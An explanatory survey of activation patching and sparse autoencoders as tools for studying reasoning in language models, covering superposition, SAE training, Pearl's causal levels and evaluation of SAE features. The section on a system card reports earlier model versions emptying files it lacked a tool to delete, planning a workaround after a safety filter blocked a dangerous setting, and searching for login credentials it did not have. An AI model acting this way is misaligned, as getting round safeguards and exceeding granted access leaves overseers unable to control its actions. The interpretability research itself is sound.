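# Activation patching and sparse autoencoders as evidence about reasoning in language models

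## Background: activations, features and patches

Activation patching and sparse autoencoders are two methods for studying what happens inside a language model, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Activation patching replaces part of the network's internal state with the value it had on a different input, and measures how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, simpler network that rebuilds the internal state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations. Researchers now use both to study how language models reason. For example, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses SAEs to look for reasoning mechanisms.

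### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in where they cut. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for the token at each position, and its layers then revise these vectors in order. The vector at a given layer and token position is an *activation*.

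Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, each of which produces an activation vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers, before the model outputs anything.

Each layer reads a running vector at each position, called the *residual stream*, and adds to it rather than overwriting it. Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights that sum to 1 for that position and all earlier ones. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix and adds their weighted sum to the stream. The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. It computes thousands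 of weighted sums of the numbers in the stream and passes each through a simple nonlinear function. Each result is the output of one *neuron*, and the MLP adds a combination of these outputs to the stream.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step. Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that enters layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is the stream that leaves it:

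$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of every attention head and MLP. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one component's output without changing the other terms at that layer.

Attention runs only backwards. A position has access to itself and to earlier positions, never to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole input. The prediction of the next token comes from there. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last position's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are *logits*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The log-probability of a token $w$ is

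$$\log p(w) = \mathrm{logit}(w) - \log \sum_v e^{\mathrm{logit}(v)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The second term is the same for every token, so the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the gap between their logits. If "Paris" has a logit 3 higher than "Rome", the model gives "Paris" about 20 times the probability, since $e^3 \approx 20$.

Each run of the model produces one token. To write a paragraph, the software repeatedly appends the new token to the input and runs the model again.

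### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting activations one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

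The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the properties have to share dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to store five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four properties in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

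Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so switching on one property also registers at about 0.31 of its strength along each neighbour's direction. If properties are rare, two of them seldom occur together, so this interference does little damage. Interference is also much easier to limit in spaces with more dimensions than a plane. Only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, but the number that can be *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the proportions this picture needs, with far fewer properties active at once than neurons and far fewer neurons than properties.

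Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, and neurons can become polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the network must split its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two kinds, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours a neuron that fires for two kinds of input.

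### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

If properties lie along directions that cut across neurons, the thing to look for is the directions. An SAE searches for them on one assumption, that each activation is a sum of only a few. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version like this:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

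The first equation is the encoder, which turns an activation $x$ from the language model into a much longer list of numbers, $z$. ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so most entries of $z$ can be exactly zero. The second equation is the decoder, which multiplies each entry of $z$ by its own direction (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$) and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$. The $b$ terms are learned offsets.

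A *feature* is one entry in this dictionary. It has an activation value, $z_i$, which changes from token to token, and a direction, which stays fixed after training. Many papers also use "feature" for a meaningful property that the model itself represents. From here on, "feature" means the dictionary entry, whether or not anyone can interpret it.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

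The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Researchers would prefer to penalise the *number* of active features, but that count changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The sum is a workable substitute, but Barez and colleagues explain that the directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could shrink every value in $z$ and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser.

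A small example shows the trade. Take an activation of three numbers, $x = (1.3, 1.6, 1.0)$, and a dictionary of four directions with the offsets set to zero:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

Suppose the encoder outputs $z = (0, 0, 1, 2)$, so that only features 3 and 4 are active. The decoder then computes

$$\hat{x} = 1 \cdot (0, 0, 1) + 2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0)$$

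The reconstruction is off by 0.1 in one coordinate, a squared error of 0.01. Features 1, 2 and 3 together could rebuild $x$ perfectly, with values 1.3, 1.6 and 1.0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this exact answer has a loss of 0.39, all from the penalty, while the two-feature answer has a loss of $0.01 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.31$. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the answer with fewer active features, despite its small error.

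The L1 penalty also pulls every active feature towards zero. In the same example, the loss is lowest when feature 3 is 0.95 rather than the correct 1.0, because the slightly low value adds little error and reduces the penalty. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem with a Top-K SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the squared error alone. The researcher then chooses the number of active features directly. Barez and colleagues report common values of $k$ from 32 to 150.

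Two numbers usually accompany an SAE. *Sparsity*, written L0, is the average number of active features per activation, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. *Explained variance* measures the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

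where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. An SAE that always output the average activation would score 0. If the squared error averages 2 and the activations' squared distance from their own mean averages 10, the explained variance is 0.8.

Real dictionaries have far more than four entries. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4. The loss doesn't refer to meaning, so after training a person or another model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a description. Testing whether the directions match structure in the language model requires separate checks.

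### What an activation patch does

An SAE leaves the language model's computation as it was. Activation patching changes it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the same model:

1. The *clean run* shows the behaviour under study. The model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", predicts "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
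2. The *corrupted run* uses a matched input that does not produce that behaviour. On "The Colosseum is in", the model predicts "Rome".
3. The *patched run* repeats the Colosseum prompt, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

After the overwrite, the rest of the computation runs as normal, except that every later step that depends on the altered vector uses the new value. The second and third runs differ only in that replacement, so it must cause any difference between their outputs. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, putting the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

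Each patch tests only one place in the model, so researchers normally repeat the third run for many layers and positions and map the effects. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) contains an early and influential map of this kind. It covers 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and it corrupts the subject's name with random noise, whereas Zhang and Nanda would replace it with another name. Without corruption, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 27.0%. With the subject corrupted, restoring the single most effective activation at the subject's last token brought the average to 19.5%.

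A researcher can replace something as large as the residual stream at one position or as small as one neuron or one SAE feature. Patching an SAE feature combines the two methods. The result depends on the prompts, the measure and the direction of the patch (corrupted activations can also go into the clean run).

Three related techniques are easy to confuse with patching. *Ablation* overwrites an activation with zeros or an average, which can disturb everything the activation carries, including information that matched prompts share. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the Colosseum run's activations also carry the fact that the sentence is in English. A patch from a matched prompt changes mainly what differs between the prompts. *Steering* adds a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model generates text.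 *Probing* trains a separate classifier to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations, without changing the model's run.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A *chain of thought* is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The term became popular with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which showed that large models write such steps without further training when the prompt includes a few worked examples. In one example, recounted in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Roger has five tennis balls, and the worked solution starts by restating that number. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). An instruction such as "Let's think step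 by step" can also prompt a model to write these steps without worked examples.

The written steps matter to the computation because each new token comes from a fresh run whose only inputs are the model's weights and the text so far. Every later run can therefore use the steps already written. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the model as sampling the steps $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and then the answer $a$ from one joint distribution, $p(r_{1:K}, a \mid x)$, given a question $x$.

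A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a problem in this way before it answers. The training usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs. Developers of all major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published by the news site Transformer.

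A researcher studying a chain of thought can examine both its text and the activations behind each token. In a model the size of Gaperon, a 1,000-token solution has 32,000 residual-stream vectors. The researcher can run an SAE on the vectors from one layer to record when each direction in its dictionary is active and how strongly, or patch one vector to measure how the output changes when that activation changes.

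## Stating what is claimed: correlation, influence, content or mechanism

Recording when a feature is active supports a claim about correlation, while changing the feature and measuring the effect supports a claim about influence. Researchers use the phrase "reasoning feature" for both claims and for stronger ones. The phrase can mean at least four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
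|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The feature is more active on reasoning text than on other text | The difference appears again on fresh text | The difference disappears on fresh text |
| Influence | Changing the feature changes the model's output | The output shifts more than it does after an equally large change in a random direction | The output stays the same, or a random change does as much |
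| Content | The feature carries a particular intermediate result, which later steps use | Swapping in another result produces the specific answer that follows from it | The answer stays the same, or changes to something else |
| Mechanism | The feature plays a stated part in a procedure | Changing each step has the stated effect on the next and leaves unrelated steps alone | A stated link is missing, or the model does just as well without it |

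A stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. A feature that is inactive on reasoning text can still change the output when a researcher activates it artificially, so a feature can have influence without correlation. A claim about content does imply influence, at least on questions whose answer depends on the result the feature is said to represent. A negative finding applies only to the prompts and sizes of change that were tested.

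### One question, four predictions

To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a person would first identify the state as Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. A language model might do the same, or it might have stored a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this question in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features stand in for a model's MLP neurons, and grouped features with related meanings, such as "the Texas features".

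If the correlation claim is true, the Texas features should be active on the Dallas question, and other features should be active instead when "Oakland" replaces "Dallas". Lindsey and colleagues found this pattern, with California features active in the Oakland version. But the pattern is also consistent with the model answering from a stored link. Text about Dallas is usually about Texas, so the Texas features could be active without contributing to the answer.

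*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) has more specific evidence of the same kind. It uses the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at intermediate layers, and finds that the intermediate entity in a two-step question already has a high probability by layer 5 of the model it studies. On its own, this reading is a correlation rather than a finding about content, even though it identifies a specific result, because it involves no intervention on the model.

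The influence claim predicts that suppressing the Texas features makes "Austin" less likely. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested this on 100 similar questions in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The middle step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. A second language model grouped the features by their descriptions and found a group for the middle step in 97 cases. Setting that group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised the probability. This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't settle the content claim, because a group that carried "Austin" directly would produce the same pattern.

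The content claim makes a much riskier prediction, that replacing the Texas features with California features should change the answer to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas question, activated the California features from the Oakland question, and got "Sacramento". If the model had produced "Houston" or nonsense, the swap would have confirmed that the features influence the answer but counted against the claim about their content. The share of swaps that produce the answer named in advance is the *flip-to-target rate*, and a general claim about content needs that rate measured over many questions.

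Even the answer "Sacramento" doesn't show that the California features represent the state, because they might represent its capital. Asking for "the largest city in the state that contains Dallas" can distinguish the two possibilities. Swapping the state should produce "Los Angeles", while swapping the capital should produce "Sacramento" or no change.

Tests that reuse a swap in this way can give mixed results. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a Canadian flag to a model that reads both images and text, and asked which region contains the country's capital. Swapping the country components changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The same type of swap failed on a question about the capital's airport code. The airport question may draw on other components, or the model may be unable to answer it for the new country. A fair test checks the second possibility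 first, by asking the question about the new country without a swap.

Another approach measures the two steps separately. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) restores one component at a time and records its effect on both the intermediate entity (using essentially a question that asks only for the state) and the final answer. A component that affects only the final answer is unlikely to carry "Texas".

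The mechanism claim is that "Dallas" leads to Texas, and that Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin. If so, suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas features but not the features that push the model to name a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features should weaken those capital-naming features but not the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues found both patterns. However, their method clamps activations before a chosen layer, which makes some effects between features match the prediction by construction, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output.

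Lindsey and colleagues also found that the two-step route coexists with a shortcut. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model has a route through Texas, but contradicts the claim that it answers only by that route. The Dallas question is also not a typical case, since they chose their examples from the successes and report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

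### Pearl's three levels

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that causality is key for interpretability claims to generalise, and they sort findings by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is refusal. Let $h$ be an activation and $y$ record whether the model refuses a request.

- *Association* means that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, so knowing the activation helps to predict refusal. This licenses "refusal is decodable from this layer". It does not license "this layer computes refusal".
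- *Intervention* compares $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde{h}))$ with $p(y)$, where "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to $\tilde{h}$. This licenses "changing this activation changes refusal under the tested conditions". It does not license "this is the refusal mechanism", or any prediction about new kinds of prompt.
- *Counterfactual* concerns one prompt, $x_0$, on which the model complied with a harmful request. The quantity is $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$, what the model would have done on that occasion with a different activation. An answer licenses a claim about that run and no others.

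They argue first that evidence from one level can't support a claim at a higher one. For example, if an earlier layer represents something that affects both $h$ and refusal, $h$ would predict refusal without causing it. Their second point is about *identifiability*, which is whether the evidence rules out rival explanations. If patching one set of components shifts the output, patching a different set may shift it just as well, so calling the first set "the circuit" assumes it is unique, which the experiment didn't test.

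The line between intervention and counterfactual is harder to defend for a language model than for a patient. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a patch, but a doctor can't see how a treated patient would have done untreated. Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also requires inferring the hidden factors behind the original run, a step that patching skips. But a transformer's logits depend only on its weights and its input, so it is unclear what hidden factors remain. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactuals coincide. Their warning is stronger for claims that a component is necessary or unique, since those claims cover alternative routes that nobody has patched.

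They classify claims inconsistently at this boundary. Their codebook for grading papers puts "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist at the end of the paper puts "X encodes Y" under association. The codebook also puts swaps between inputs at the intervention level, while the checklist puts the same kind of swap under counterfactuals.

Pearl's levels also don't separate influence from content and mechanism, a distinction that matters for reasoning. Correlation corresponds to association, and influence to intervention. Tests of content and mechanism are interventions too, but they require predicting a result that rival explanations would not. "Austin became less likely" and "the answer became Sacramento" are both intervention results, but the second rules out far more rival explanations.

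Joshi and colleagues also estimated how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, graded claims from 50 interpretability papers under human oversight. In 53.5% of the 185 claims with a valid score, the wording implied a higher level of evidence than the method provided. The gap was usually one level, as when a paper describes a patching result as "the circuit".

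The number depends on how the claims are graded. It falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. When seven models graded the claims from identical instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The grading also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures how readers could interpret the wording, and they warn against using it to call the findings themselves unreliable.

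### Three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set a stricter standard for single SAE features. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

1. *Specificity.* It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
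2. *No response to mere cues.* It stays inactive on non-reasoning text that contains a cue, which is a word or phrase common in reasoning text, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
3. *Stability under paraphrase.* Its activation stays about the same when the wording, tone or style changes and the logic doesn't.

Ma and colleagues' motivating example is a feature that detects the word "wait". Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, so this feature separates reasoning text from ordinary text very well. Steering it makes the model write "wait" more often, which may change what comes next. Neither result shows that the feature represents reconsidering, because it would also activate on "wait for the bus" and would not activate if the model wrote "hold on" instead. Ma and colleagues found no feature that met all three criteria.

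The "wait" feature could still plausibly help to trigger a re-check, because every word a model writes becomes input to its later runs. If it does, "this feature helps to start a re-check" could be true as a claim about mechanism, even though the feature fails the second and third criteria. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be a real part of how reasoning is expressed. To test whether the feature helps to start a re-check, a researcher could keep the word "wait" in the text and suppress the feature. If the re-check still happens, the written word is enough and the feature is at most one way of producing it. If the re-check stops, while other words in the same place still have their usual effects, the feature has a role that the criteria miss.

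Reasoning spread over many features is a harder case, because an SAE may largely discard it. Ma and colleagues show this in an idealised model, in which an activation contains a cue along one direction and reasoning-related variation along many others, all perpendicular to one another. If the cue has strength 1 and the variation has a typical length of 1 spread evenly over 100 directions, each coordinate of the variation is around 0.1. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$, the best sparse code moves every coordinate 0.2 towards zero and sets any with a magnitude below 0.2 to zero. This reduces the cue to 0.8. If the other coordinates follow a normal distribution, about 5% of them remain nonzero, and they keep only about 1% of the variation's squared length. The dictionary contains every direction it needs, so the loss comes entirely from the penalty.

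In such a model, every feature could fail the criteria even though the activations held a good deal of information about the reasoning. A group of features might pass even if each member fails, but then researchers should name the group in their claim and change all its features together when testing it. Ma and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusions to single features picked by comparing activity on reasoning and non-reasoning text. Their results don't rule out features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that many features represent jointly or in a nonlinear way.

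A more basic objection is that all three criteria describe the text on which a feature is active, not what the feature does in a computation. A Texas feature fails on specificity because it is active on a travel guide to Texas, even though swapping it changes the answer to the Dallas question exactly as predicted. Conversely, a feature could be active on every real derivation, however it is worded, without its removal ever changing an answer. It would meet all three criteria but play no part in the reasoning.

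The criteria are best read as a demanding test of the correlation claim. They help establish that a feature tracks reasoning in general rather than vocabulary. To show that the feature does part of the reasoning, researchers need to change it and predict the result.

### Features as evidence of what a model was thinking

AI developers make such claims in official safety documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses SAE features to interpret episodes of bad behaviour in earlier versions of the model.

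In one episode the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it considered doing this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic describes the model as ignoring an implied restriction "which the model internally represents as morally wrong". That is a claim about content, but the evidence is a correlation. The feature was active, and its label comes from other texts on which it is active. The feature might have tracked an apologetic tone instead. A test of content would need a more specific prediction, for example that adding the feature during a *permitted* deletion makes the model describe that deletion as a violation when asked about it.

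Anthropic is more careful about another episode, in which a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script and the model planned a workaround. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active. Anthropic interprets these features as tracking that the model was getting around a check, but says they don't show that the model thought this was wrong.

The best-supported claim concerns an episode in which the model searched for login credentials it didn't have. Anthropic steered a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in both directions and sampled many continuations. Steering it down reduced the searching, and the model approached the task by ordinary means. Steering it up also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue more often. This is solid evidence that the feature influences the behavior, and it shows that testing only one direction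 can be misleading.

Anthropic then suggests a mechanism in which weak activation makes the risky idea more salient, and strong activation engages a "guilt/refusal circuit" that overrides it. In support, it reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all for negative emotions. The closest three have a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature, where 1 would mean the same direction. That resemblance fits the suggested mechanism, but testing the mechanism would require blocking the proposed refusal step and checking whether strong steering then stops producing refusals.

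## Checking the autoencoder before using its features

Anthropic's interpretations all assume that its SAE's features match properties the model represents. Training doesn't guarantee this, because very different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well. In a plane, for example, any two directions that aren't parallel can rebuild every point, so we can't tell from a perfect reconstruction which two the model uses. Requiring sparsity narrows the choice, but often not enough.

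### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from directions they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and formed each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data. The four types were Top-K; Batch Top-K, which keeps the largest values across a batch of activations rather than within each one; JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature; and Matryoshka, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

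In the more realistic version of the test, some directions appear in about 1 in 16 activations and others in as few as 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-K recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9%. The other three still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For Batch Top-K, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

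The test is harder than a real model in one respect. It packs 20 active directions into 100 dimensions, whereas a typical SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model has 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. But Top-K scored nearly perfectly on the equal-frequency version, so that version is solvable. The directions also occur independently of one another, which should make them easier to separate than in a real model. It therefore seems safe to conclude that an SAE can explain around 70% of the variance with a mostly wrong dictionary. The test doesn't show whether SAEs for real models are that wrong.

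### Dictionaries that are partly random

To study real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared these with three baselines, in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values:

- *Frozen decoder.* Every feature has a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each feature is active.
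- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder's weights are random and never change, so each feature responds to a random pattern. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions start out random and can move, but only within a limit. If a direction's cosine similarity with its starting point falls below 0.8, the training code moves it back to 0.8.

If standard tests measure whether an SAE has found meaningful directions, trained SAEs should beat these baselines easily. The headline results are much closer than that:

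- *Interpretability* was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs. The score is a language model's accuracy at predicting, from a feature's description, which passages activate it.
- *Probing* accuracy was 0.69 against 0.72. This test uses a single feature to detect a concept, such as a profession, and guessing scores 0.5.
- *Causal editing* was 0.73 against 0.72. This test transfers feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts about Paris alone. The score averages success at both.

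However, these figures come from different baselines, and no baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The table shows the Batch Top-K results with 160 active features.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

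An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would leave every other fact intact. By that standard, the frozen decoder's edits barely work. Across three model layers and two SAE types, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though the gaps were often small.

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing, but it is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point equals 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular one, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Training can set the perpendicular part freely. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can be almost 30 times better aligned with a useful direction than a random one would be.

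Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true direction lying within the reach of any feature is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match but not a partial one. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the perpendicular part to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. This result weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because 0.31 is still about 15 times the chance level. The soft-frozen baseline is best seen as a lightly trained SAE. Its results show that a dictionary can pass these tests with inaccurate directions, but not that random directions are enough. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

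### What the standard tests can detect

Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE to measure the test's noise, and checked whether scores rose during training, as they should. For the tests that allow it, Chanin also compared scores with the ground truth on 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activations.

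Two tests were poor measures of SAE quality. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) measures whether removing a few features damages a classifier for one concept more than classifiers for similar concepts. At the standard setting, TPP scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the SAEs' true quality. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) measures whether removing features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as using gender to predict profession. SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Scores on both tests sometimes fell as training went on.

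The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five. But even good tests can be too easy. On one synthetic probing task, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although the average similarity between an SAE's features and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also ran all six tests on a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and on two damaged copies of that SAE. One copy has a shuffled decoder, so each feature is active at the usual times but has another feature's direction. The other has random weights, with a threshold that keeps the usual number of features active.

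| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, standard | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113-dataset version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't change probing or interpretability scores, because those tests use only the feature activations. This helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder did so well at probing. It also means a high interpretability score isn't evidence about what happens when a researcher adds or removes a feature's direction.

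The random SAE did worse than the original on all six tests, which is evidence that training an SAE achieves something. This doesn't contradict the near-ties with the frozen baselines, because Korznikov and colleagues trained the parts they didn't freeze. But the random SAE still scored 0.74 on probing, which shows how high a score can be without any learning.

### Interpretable features in untrained models

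Interpretability scores can also fail to distinguish a trained language model from a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

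A likely explanation is that a random network still carries information about which token it received. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. A feature that detects the word "wait" therefore doesn't require reasoning or any other learned computation, but it would still get a clear description and a high score.

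The result doesn't hold for every model. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap in their smaller models, and they cite work on chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Features that change with the seed

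The random *seed* determines an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M shared 42%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in no other run.

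Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87. So even a feature with a clear meaning may not reappear. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than Top-K SAEs.

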